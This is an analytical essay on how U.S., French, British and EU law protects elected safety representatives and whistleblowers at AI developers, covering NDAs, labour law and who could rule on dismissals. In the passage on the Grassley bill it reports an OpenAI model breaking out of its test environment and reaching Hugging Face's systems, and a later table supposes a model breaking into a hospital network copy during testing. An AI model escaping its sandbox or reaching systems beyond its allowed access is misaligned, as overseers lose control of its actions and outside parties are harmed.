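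The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can bring fines of up to $1 million. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the retaliation fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit might. It also points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a reported danger if nobody has broken the law. The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries should give the first public sign of how much staff use the law.

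New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. An amendment in March 2026 removed the whole section, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York's general whistleblower law still covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even to one person, and it protects contractors too. An evaluator in New York may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco, though still only after the dismissal. Illinois has since passed a third state law, with whistleblower protections that begin in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

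Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee a year later, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the Grassley bill the strongest proposal so far because it would cover dangers that break no law. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

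The federal bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration under agreements staff signed when they joined. But an engineer dismissed on 2 March 2027 who complained to the Department of Labor on 1 April might have to wait until 28 September to take the case to federal court. If the engineer won, double back pay would partly compensate for the wait.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, has covered staff at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for years, and Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November 2026. It protects employees who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress that they reasonably believe the company is defrauding shareholders or breaking securities rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for Trevor Murray, a strategist whom the bank UBS had dismissed, and held that such employees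 need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The Department of Labor can order the company to take an employee back while the case continues, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce those orders.

Suppose Anthropic's annual report told investors that the company completes a fixed set of safety tests before every release, and an evaluator knew this was false. Reporting it could count as reporting shareholder fraud. But lawyers who draft annual reports much prefer to write only that testing may fail to find some dangers, and that statement would leave the evaluator with nothing to report under this law.

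State protections may not last. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give AI staff federal whistleblower protection but also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and an executive order of December 2025 raised the possibility of suing states over them, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A state that required prior approval of dismissals only at AI developers would be an obvious target. The state might do better to cover safety representatives in several dangerous industries, including AI, under its ordinary employment law.

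### Would federal labour law protect a representative?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven machinists whom a Baltimore factory had dismissed for walking out of a freezing workshop. When an employee complains alone, the Act normally protects them only if they are also speaking for others. An elected representative clearly speaks for others, so being elected strengthens their claim to protection even without a new law.

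The complaint must also concern the employees' interests as employees, and many safety concerns at an AI developer might fail that test. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, considered a case in which two employees of a New York nursing home had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The board held that the Act did not protect the call because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not about their own working conditions. By the same reasoning, a representative who warned that a model could help criminals would be acting for the public. A representative would have a much stronger claim to protection if the complaint was that managers had given evaluators two days to do two weeks' work and told them to sign the results anyway.

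Employees who publicly criticise their employer's product also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets did not mention it, and the court treated the leaflets as disloyal.

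The National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025. Two new members took office on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and the Senate confirmed another in August. Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026) explains that the new Republican majority can overturn earlier rulings. By custom that takes three votes, so the board had until then left the most disputed decisions of the Biden years alone, according to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026). The board also has to wait for a suitable case. One decision it might overturn is a 2023 ruling that made it easier to show that someone who speaks up in a meeting is acting for the group.

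Even when the board protects someone, it acts late. In January 2026 the board ordered an ambulance service to restore jobs it had eliminated, reinstate the employees and compensate them for foreseeable losses (Proskauer, *NLRB Refrain from Overturning Biden-Era Precedent for Now*, 2026). The following month the board's general counsel told regional offices to seek early settlements and keep the stronger remedies for egregious cases (Troutman Pepper Locke, *2026 NLRB Update*, 2026), so a dismissed representative would probably be offered money.

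Supervisors have no protection under the Act. The definition covers anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, and one of these powers is enough. A senior researcher who assigns work to three others may be a supervisor without knowing it. Since the Supreme Court's 1974 *Bell Aerospace* ruling, the Act has also excluded managerial employees, meaning those who make and carry out the employer's policies. A company could argue that a representative with power to delay a release is a managerial employee.

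### The ban on company-dominated committees

In the 1920s and 1930s many American companies set up employee committees to keep real unions out. Section 8(a)(2) of the Act therefore forbids an employer to dominate or support a "labor organization". The Act defines that term broadly to include any employee representation committee or plan that exists, even partly, to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work.

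The board applied this rule in 1992 to Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts with about 200 employees. After staff objected to changes in pay and attendance rules, the company had formed five "action committees" of employees and managers to discuss subjects such as absenteeism and bonuses. Management chose the subjects, limited the number of members and paid them for their time. The board held that the committees were labour organisations and that the company had dominated them, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1994.

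A 1993 ruling on the chemical company DuPont is closer to this proposal, because six of the committees in the case dealt with safety. The board explained that a committee deals with the employer if it regularly makes proposals and management accepts or rejects them. It ruled the safety committees unlawful because managers sat on them, could block any proposal and controlled how the committees ran. But it allowed the company's day-long safety conferences, where employees shared ideas without making proposals as a group.

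Eight representatives who put written questions to management and get written answers would almost certainly be dealing with the employer in this sense. They could avoid this by having the authority to make some decisions themselves. In 2001 the board considered employee teams at a can factory in Texas, some of which could stop a production line. It held that the teams were not labour organisations, because they were exercising management's powers rather than making proposals to management. So an arrangement in which representatives can only ask questions is more likely to breach section 8(a)(2) than one in which they can halt a release, although representatives who can halt a release are more likely to lose their personal protection as managerial employees.

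A body that discusses only dangers to the public would also fall outside the definition if a dangerous model is not one of the employees' "conditions of work". But an employer would use the same argument to deny the representatives protection as employees acting together. A company that wants lawful elected representatives could therefore limit them strictly to public safety and protect them by contract. This limit would be hard to keep in practice, because staff who think a model is unsafe often also think they have too little time to test it, and a representative who raises their workload with management is discussing working conditions.

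The proposal may still be workable. The usual remedy for breaking section 8(a)(2) is an order to disband the committee or stop supporting it, and the board acts only if somebody files a charge. A union trying to organise the company's staff would have reason to file one. Congress could also change the law. In 1996 it passed the TEAM Act, which would have allowed more cooperation of this kind outside unions, but President Clinton vetoed it because he thought it would let companies set up rivals to unions that they controlled.

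### Elected safety committees that already exist

Several states still require safety committees. Washington's rule applies to any employer with eleven or more people on the same shift at the same location. Employees must elect at least as many members as management appoints, for terms of no more than a year, and the committee elects its own chair. It reviews inspection reports and accident investigations and discusses whether the company's accident prevention is working. Minnesota requires committees at employers with more than 25 staff and lets employees choose their own members.

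These rules cover offices as well as sawmills. Microsoft, which trains its own AI models, has its headquarters near Seattle, so its staff there already have a right to elect colleagues to a safety committee. The committee deals with hazards to people in the building, and nothing in the rules would let it ask whether a model can break into computer networks.

Committee members also have only the ordinary American protection. Washington forbids retaliation against people who raise safety issues, and a dismissed member has 90 days to complain to the state's labour department. The rule does not require a secret ballot either. Still, it shows that an American state can require companies to hold elections for a safety role, and that large technology companies can operate under such a requirement.

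How these committees fit with the DuPont ruling is unclear, because they too make proposals to management about working conditions. They have operated for decades, and no court seems to have struck them down on that ground. A new state law for AI developers might fare worse in court. A 1959 Supreme Court ruling bars states from regulating conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or prohibits, and courts still enforce it. In November 2025 a federal judge sided with Amazon and provisionally blocked a New York law that would have let the state's labour board take up cases the national board was neglecting.

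States may still set minimum terms of employment. In 2021, New York City barred fast-food chains from dismissing workers without just cause. Restaurant owners argued that federal labour law overrode the measure, but a federal appeals court rejected their argument in 2024. The ruling supports the case for requiring prior approval of dismissals, since a rule about when a company may dismiss a particular person looks much like a minimum term of employment. A rule creating a committee that negotiates with management may be more likely to be overridden, because it looks more like regulation of labour relations. A cautious state legislature might therefore protect individual representatives from dismissal and say as little as possible about how they deal with the company as a group.

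### Could a company bind itself by contract?

At-will employment is only a default, so a company can agree to something else. Chief executives' contracts commonly make it expensive to remove them without cause. An AI developer could offer its safety representatives similar terms, and also promise not to dismiss one without a named outsider's prior approval.

A promise in a staff handbook would be too weak. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a policy of offering its managers other posts instead of dismissing them. It withdrew the policy in 1992, and in 2000 the California Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal because an employer can end a policy that has no end date after a reasonable time if it gives notice. An AI developer should therefore put its promise in a contract that each representative signs on taking office. The contract should protect the representative for the whole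 term and a period afterwards, prevent the company from changing the promise without the representative's consent, and expressly override the at-will clause in the original employment contract.

Enforcement is harder, because a California court will not normally order a company to employ someone just because a contract requires it. The court will award money instead, which an AI developer may be willing to pay. The contract could fix a larger sum in advance, but courts refuse to enforce sums that are plainly penalties. The contract could also make all the representative's unvested shares vest at once on an unapproved dismissal, but someone with $3 million in unvested stock would then have a reason to provoke a dismissal. Letting the shares keep vesting on the usual schedule until the dispute is over would be safer.

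Arbitration could be useful here, although whistleblowers' advocates rightly distrust it when a company imposes it. The parties can give an arbitrator the power to reinstate the representative, and courts will usually uphold the award. The United Steelworkers union has gone further and won what it calls "justice and dignity" clauses in some of its contracts. Under these, an employee accused of most kinds of misconduct stays at work until the grievance procedure ends, with exceptions for offenses such as violence and theft. Some American employers have thus already agreed to something close to prior approval, but under pressure from a union that could strike.

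SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, and a developer could also write the promise into that framework. Breaking the promise could then violate state law, with a penalty of up to $1 million, and any employee could report it. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons. If a listed company also described the protection to its investors, a false description could be a securities violation.

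If the company's managers wrote the rules for the representatives' office, picked its topics and ran the election, it would look a lot like the committees in Electromation. The staff should draft the rules and an outside body should hold the vote, with the company agreeing only to answer questions and respect the result. The Act expressly lets employees confer with management during working hours without losing pay, but the company's lawyers would want to scrutinize anything more generous, such as paying for the representatives' training or experts.

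## What do non-disclosure agreements change?

A non-disclosure agreement can silence a safety representative even when the company cannot dismiss them. Requiring prior approval for a dismissal protects the representative's job, but the company could still sue them for revealing confidential information, or cancel their shares if the contract allows it. Representatives would therefore need a separate right to share what they learn. In France, committee members may repeat what they hear unless it is genuinely confidential and the employer has told them so.

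Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work, then publicly criticised the company despite having signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she had always been ready to lose her job but thought that "being sued by Google is different". Someone who loses a job can look for another, but a lawsuit can use up their savings and may begin long after they have left.

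Non-disclosure agreements and non-disparagement clauses restrict different statements. Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example leaves and tells a journalist that the company tests its models badly. This reveals nothing confidential but would breach a non-disparagement clause. Adding that the team ran only 40 of its 200 hacking tests would probably breach the non-disclosure agreement as well.

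### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit papers. He wrote on an online forum that he had given up his equity, which he valued at about 85% of his family's net worth, to stay free to criticise the company.

On 17 May the news site Vox reported that the papers banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. People who had signed could not safely warn their colleagues, which helps explain why the terms stayed hidden for so long.

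Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the next day in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe. They included incorporation papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature, according to Business Insider. In an extract from the Vox report that Hasnain reposted, a separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release or lose their units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed that letter. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days.

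Altman may have signed the incorporation papers without reading them closely. But in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), a former employee later accused him of lying to staff about how much he had known.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI did not release anyone from the duty to protect confidential information, so former employees still could not publish a test log, though most could now criticise the company.

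OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but it had little need to as long as people signed. A safety representative with millions of dollars in vested shares would be under the same pressure, and requiring prior approval for dismissal would not relieve it. The rules creating the office should forbid companies from making vested equity depend on silence.

Unvested equity is a different problem because staff lose it simply by leaving, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Few people with a larger grant would give it up.

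### What the main developers allow now

Anthropic and OpenAI say they no longer use one-sided non-disparagement clauses when staff leave. Google changed its position in November 2026, after the Washington Post reported on the lifetime ban that Liguori had signed. Dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One told the newspaper that even if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

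A Google executive told British staff that the company does not apply the ban to people who have left. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google has also removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts, but employees want it to amend the old ones too. They are right to, because a later executive could reverse a promise that is not in the contract. The promise also would not help a safety representative, who would still be an employee and therefore covered by the ban.

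Meta has gone furthest in enforcing such a clause. In March 2025 an arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company. A British MP later said Meta was seeking $50,000 for each breach of the order. AI developers also sue over confidential information, as xAI did in August 2025 when it accused a former engineer of taking trade secrets to OpenAI. There seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone over a safety warning, which may mean companies are showing restraint or staff are careful.

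The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 were about confidentiality rather than criticism. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each person's account. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it had not. According to the letter the three published, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Mikita Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

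OpenAI disputes these accounts but has not published its evidence. Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which a company has good reason to keep confidential.

Even if the three are right, the law may not help them. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains that California's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to private groups or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. That seems reasonable for a group the company has never dealt with, but less so for an evaluator it has invited in.

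### Which contract terms American law already limits

A company cannot enforce everything it puts in a confidentiality agreement. Besides the whistleblower statutes, four rules matter most.

| Rule | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Contracts or threats that impede people from telling the SEC about possible securities violations | Dangers that mislead no investor |
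| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Trade-secret claims over confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or a lawyer | Dangers that break no law |
| California's Silenced No More Act | Employment and exit agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful acts at work | Lawful but dangerous decisions |
| The National Labor Relations Board's *McLaren Macomb* decision | Severance offers with broad silence clauses | Supervisors, and a board that may overturn it |

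The SEC can act against a confidentiality clause before anyone enforces it. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss them without the legal department's permission, although it knew of nobody whom the promise had stopped from reporting to the SEC. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that made no exception for reports to the SEC. It has also acted against companies that are not publicly traded. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected staff who made lawful disclosures.

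The Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected such reports since 2016, but an employee may have to prove in court that the protection applies. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. Unum sued him, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because nobody had yet established what he had taken or how he meant to use it. The Act bars only claims under trade-secret law, so a company might sue for breach of contract instead.

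California's rule, which took effect in 2022, gives departing employees at least five business days to consider an exit agreement, about the same as the seven calendar days OpenAI allowed in the cases Vox saw. It also lets companies protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

In *McLaren Macomb*, a Michigan hospital offered severance pay to eleven employees it had permanently laid off. The agreements barred them, with no time limit, from discussing the terms with anyone and from making statements that could harm the hospital (Hunton, *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights*). In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board held that merely offering such terms was unlawful, because they discouraged employees from using their rights under federal labour law.

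A judge had allowed the terms under the board's earlier, more lenient approach. According to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, the judge reasoned that signing was voluntary, that only departed workers received the offer, and that it did not affect benefits they had already earned. OpenAI's 2024 papers did threaten something staff had already earned, so they might have failed even that test. The Sixth Circuit enforced the board's order in 2024 without deciding whether the board had been right to change its approach.

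*McLaren Macomb* still seems to stand, but perhaps not for long. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applied the decision to a phone retailer whose ban on criticism was expressly "as broad as possible" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The board then lacked the votes to overturn it (Franczek, *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*). The new Republican majority has enough votes, and the board's general counsel has listed the decision among the rulings to challenge (Foley, *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*). The new majority's first reversal was on a different subject, the discipline of workers who lose their temper during protests (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

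Most of these rules protect reports to the government about broken laws. None clearly lets a representative tell the people who elected them that an unreleased model did something alarming in a test.

### The French duty of discretion

In 1966 the French Parliament added a duty of discretion to works committee members' older duty to keep manufacturing secrets. The duty of discretion now applies to members of the social and economic committee. It covers information only if the information is confidential by nature and the employer has presented it as confidential. A manager therefore cannot complain afterwards about the disclosure of a document that nobody marked as confidential, and cannot make ordinary information, such as the canteen budget, subject to the duty by marking it.

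Members can still report to their voters. The committee's secretary can post or circulate the approved minutes, and members can discuss anything the duty does not cover. Experts the committee brings in have the same duty.

French courts also limit employers' use of the confidential label. In November 2014 the Cour de cassation ruled that a company had unlawfully hindered committee members in preparing for their meetings by marking every document for a consultation as confidential. The court held that an employer must show why its legitimate interests require secrecy, and the company had to restart the consultation. A member who ignores a valid label can still face punishment. In 2012 the court accepted that a member who had passed confidential information to journalists had breached the duty of confidentiality.

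Under a 2018 law based on a European directive, a company cannot use trade-secret law against an employee who gives a representative information that the representative needs for the job. The information remains a secret with respect to everyone else. The evaluator with doubts about a test log would need this protection, because a representative's right to speak is of little use if employees are afraid to share information.

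An AI developer should apply the strictest secrecy to its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Weights resemble manufacturing secrets in French law, under which an employee who reveals one can face two years in prison. A representative would almost never need access to the weights, and METR's reviewers did not need it either.

Security flaws need secrecy for a limited time. A representative who learns of one should be able to ask whether the company is repairing it, but should not describe it to 375 constituents. French employers keep a database of company information for the committee, and must state how long each confidential item in it will stay confidential. An AI developer could likewise set a date when a flaw's confidentiality expires, so that it does not stay secret for years because nobody has fixed it.

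Unreleased test results are a harder case. A company has a good reason to hide how a model broke into a network, but a much weaker reason to hide that the team never finished its tests. Under the French approach, the company could not simply mark the whole test log confidential. The representative could tell colleagues that important tests were missing and that management had not explained why, while keeping the detailed results private.

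French courts would be too slow to settle a dispute over a confidentiality label when a model release is days away, so someone else would have to rule within a day. Until then the label should hold, because a disclosure can't be undone, but the label should never stop the representative from going to the board or a regulator.

### Five facts about one release

Suppose the security engineer who represents the evaluator learns five things in the week of the release. The table shows whom the engineer could tell under rules that combine the French duty with a right to report to a regulator. These rules are a possible design, not current American law.

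| Fact | Colleagues | Board | Regulator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers gave the evaluators two days for two weeks' work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The team skipped 160 of the 200 hacking tests promised in the company's published safety framework | Yes, but not which tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| In one test, the model broke into a copy of a hospital's network | Only those working on the model | Yes | Yes | No |
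| A flaw in the company's servers could let outsiders copy the weights | Only the security team | Yes, without technical details | Yes, through a secure channel | No |
| The company has announced that it ran all 200 tests, which is false | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the board and regulator fail to act |

The impossible deadline is a working condition, which federal labour law normally lets employees discuss, even in public. The engineer can probably already report the skipped tests to California's attorney general, since the company had promised to run them.

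Current law is weakest in the case of the hospital test. The company may not have broken any law or promise, so the trade-secret immunity would probably not cover a report to a regulator. California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk might exclude such a report too. A legislature creating the office would need to protect reports of serious danger even if no one had broken a law.

The false announcement is the only confidential matter in the table that could justify going to the press. A company that had to show a legitimate interest in secrecy would struggle to justify hiding that its own public statement was untrue. European whistleblower law lets people go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, normally within three months. For an AI release, a deadline of a few days would make more sense. The engineer could then say that the announcement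 was false, but would have no reason to publish the log.

### Would wider access mean more leaks?

Sharing a secret with representatives makes a leak somewhat more likely, because every extra person who knows it could reveal it. The relative increase depends on how many people already know. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 employees can read the test log, the chance of at least one leak is about 18.1%, and adding eight representatives raises it to 18.8%. But if only five people know about the server flaw, telling all eight representatives raises the chance from 0.5% to 1.3%. A company could reasonably insist that only one representative learn of the flaw, which would keep the chance at about 0.6%.

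These figures assume that representatives are no more likely to leak than anyone else. But voters may choose someone who distrusts management, and a representative's broad access to documents would be unusually useful to a foreign spy. Representatives should therefore read the most sensitive material on company computers that record what they open and prevent copying. They should also go through the same security checks as other staff with similar access.

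An elected representative might also prevent some leaks. Staff may go anonymously to journalists because they see no other way to be heard, and some might prefer to tell a colleague who can write to the board. There is no good evidence on how many would.

A company could still dismiss a representative for leaking, even if an authority had to approve the dismissal first. If the representative gave model weights to a rival, the authority should approve it. The company would have a much weaker case if the representative had told colleagues about missing tests and the only evidence of misconduct was that every page of the log was stamped confidential.

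## Who could decide whether a representative may be dismissed?

In France, the labour inspectorate already decides whether a representative may be dismissed, because the law on elected committees covers AI developers like any other employer. Other countries would have to choose an authority, and the best choice is probably a labour agency that can call on technical advisers and must rule within days. A company that creates these representatives without a law requiring it could name a private arbitrator instead.

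### Elected committees at AI developers in France

A company must hold elections for a social and economic committee once it has had at least 11 employees for 12 months in a row, according to Business France's *The Social and Economic Committee (CSE)*. Staff at companies with 11 to 20 employees elect one member and one alternate, according to Service-Public's *CSE elections in companies with 11 or more employees*. If nobody stands, the employer files a "report of deficiency" and operates without a committee.

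Mistral AI, the leading French developer, is well above the threshold. Welcome to the Jungle's undated company profile, *Mistral Ai*, lists more than 280 staff across offices in several countries. If only 140 of them worked in France, they would elect seven full committee members. Mistral's job advert *Labour Legal Counsel* sought a lawyer to advise on the "CSE and associated employee representative bodies", which suggests that the company has a committee or expects one. Mistral would need the inspector's approval to dismiss an engineer elected to such a committee.

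The same law covers the French offices of American developers. Google is far above the threshold, and its staff in France were among those it offered voluntary exit packages in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan*). OpenAI and Anthropic opened their Paris offices more recently, so one or both may not yet have had to hold an election.

A committee in Paris has little influence over a decision made in San Francisco. French courts expect the local employer to consult the committee before carrying out a parent company's decision in France, but the committee cannot summon the parent's executives. If the committee asked why an evaluation team in California had skipped 160 tests, the French director could truthfully reply that the Paris office had never seen the test log.

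The committee has more influence over what French staff use at work. The 2025 Nanterre order on new AI tools concerned a pilot deployment, according to UGGC Avocats' *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. So if an American developer gave its Paris staff an unreleased model to use at work, the committee could argue that the company had to consult it first. If consulted, the committee would at least learn that the model existed, but the consultation would concern the model's effects on staff, and any delay would apply only in France.

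### Google DeepMind's staff in London

British employers do not have to set up an elected committee on the basis of headcount alone, so the union campaign at Google DeepMind is the most likely way for its London employees to gain representatives.

In May 2026, 98% of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted wanted the union to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Some headlines implied a broader vote. The company told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". It declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. The unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November. Staff cannot vote until the committee has accepted the application and settled any dispute over which employees the unions would represent, and they had not voted by 1 December.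 According to Steinhorn, a simple majority of the votes cast would be enough to win a ballot.

The committee usually moves within weeks. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) shows that it took 29 days to accept an application in a case about security guards and receptionists. At that pace, it would accept the DeepMind application around 11 December. A dispute over which employees to include could delay this further. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation needed a hearing on that question because the two sides disagreed about managers. A similar dispute could arise over DeepMind's senior researchers.

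According to CWU, the unions want the right to refuse projects and an independent ethics body. Winning the ballot would not oblige the company to grant either.

Winning recognition would, however, let the union appoint workplace safety representatives, who have better protection than most employees in Britain. A representative dismissed for doing that job can apply to an employment tribunal within seven days for interim relief, as a dismissed whistleblower can. If the tribunal thinks the representative is likely to win, it can order the employer to take them back or, if the employer refuses, to keep paying them until the case ends. But workplace safety representatives deal with hazards to staff, and Google could argue that warning about a model's danger to the public was not part of the job.

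Staff could also get elected representatives without a union. Under British regulations from 2004, 2% of an employer's workforce, with a minimum of 15 people, can ask for representatives whom the company must inform and consult about its plans. If the company tells those representatives to keep something secret, they can already ask a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to rule on whether that is reasonable. The committee does not rule on dismissals.

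### What EU whistleblower law adds

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. An evaluator in Paris who found that a team had skipped most of its hacking tests could therefore have a breach to report. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, which would help the evaluator if the company had technically complied with them.

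The evaluator could report directly to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. If the company then dismissed the evaluator, it would have to prove that it had a justified reason unconnected with the report. In California, the employee must first show a connection between the report and the dismissal.

The directive also protects colleagues who help a whistleblower report, and its preamble extends this protection to employee representatives who advise one. French law goes further than the directive by covering threats to the public interest even if nobody has broken a rule.

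None of this requires approval before a dismissal. EU countries must offer some form of interim relief, but the employee has to ask for it, usually after losing the job. The directive does not bind Britain. It would also do little for an evaluator in San Francisco, who can send a report to the AI Office but whose dismissal would fall under American law.

### Five possible authorities

A country that required prior approval for dismissing a representative could give the decision to a public body or a court, and a company that adopted the same rule voluntarily could name an arbitrator or a trustee.

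| Authority | Independence | Technical competence | Speed | Access to secrets | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour agency | Strong against the company, weaker against the government | High on dismissals, low on AI | Days or months, depending on staff and deadlines | Needs new security rules | Strong if an unapproved dismissal is void |
| AI safety regulator | At risk from close ties to the companies | High on AI, low on dismissals | Fast if it already knows the model | Probably has it already | Strong if the law provides it |
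| Court | Strongest | Low, but can appoint experts | Days for an emergency order, years for a full case | Can hear evidence in private | Strongest |
| Private arbitrator | Depends on who chooses and pays | The parties can pick a specialist | Days | Set by contract | Needs a court's help if the company resists |
| Trustee named in the charter | Weakest | Varies | Days | Probably full | Only what the charter gives |

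The authority would not need much technical expertise of its own. If the company says it is dismissing the security engineer for copying a test log, the main questions are how it treated other people who copied such logs and when managers started looking for misconduct. Labour inspectors routinely investigate such questions. The authority would need a specialist to judge how much harm the copied log could do, but it could borrow one from the AI regulator for a day.

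An AI regulator has a conflict of interest that a labour agency lacks. The representative may be one of the regulator's main sources of information, so the company could reasonably suspect it of protecting an informant. If the regulator's officials hope to work for the company later, the representative could suspect them of favouring the company.

Courts are the most trustworthy of the five but would be a poor choice to make the first decision. A judge can issue an emergency order within a day, but deciding who leaked a file may require weeks of evidence. Courts would be better suited to hearing appeals and enforcing rulings.

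Arbitrators can be quick and expert, but a company that chooses and pays the arbitrator for each case will tend to pick people who rule in its favour. The representatives should have an equal say in the choice, and the arbitrator should serve for a fixed term. General Motors and the car workers' union did something similar in 1940, when they agreed on a standing umpire to settle grievances. Over time, a standing umpire learns which excuses are usual at the company, something an outsider hearing a first case would not know.

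A trustee would be the easiest decision-maker to appoint. In 2023 Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can elect some of its directors. Trustees like these could also rule on dismissals. But they would sometimes have to overrule managers appointed by directors they had chosen, and they might prefer to save their influence for larger matters. If the company can amend its charter, it can also remove the trustees' power to rule on dismissals.

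A labour agency would also hear more cases than a body created for AI alone. If it protected representatives in mines and chemical plants too, it would hear enough to decide them consistently.

### American miners who return to work during the case

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 contains the nearest American substitute for prior approval. An operator can dismiss a miner without permission, but a judge can quickly order the operator to take the miner back while the case continues. Any two miners can also name someone to represent them on safety, and the Act forbids retaliation against that person.

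A dismissed miner has 60 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which must start investigating within 15 days of receiving the complaint. If the department finds that the complaint was "not frivolously brought", it asks an independent commission to reinstate the miner temporarily. The operator has ten days to ask for a hearing, the hearing normally follows within another ten, and the judge rules within seven days after that. These steps take at most about 27 days. An appeal does not normally suspend a reinstatement order.

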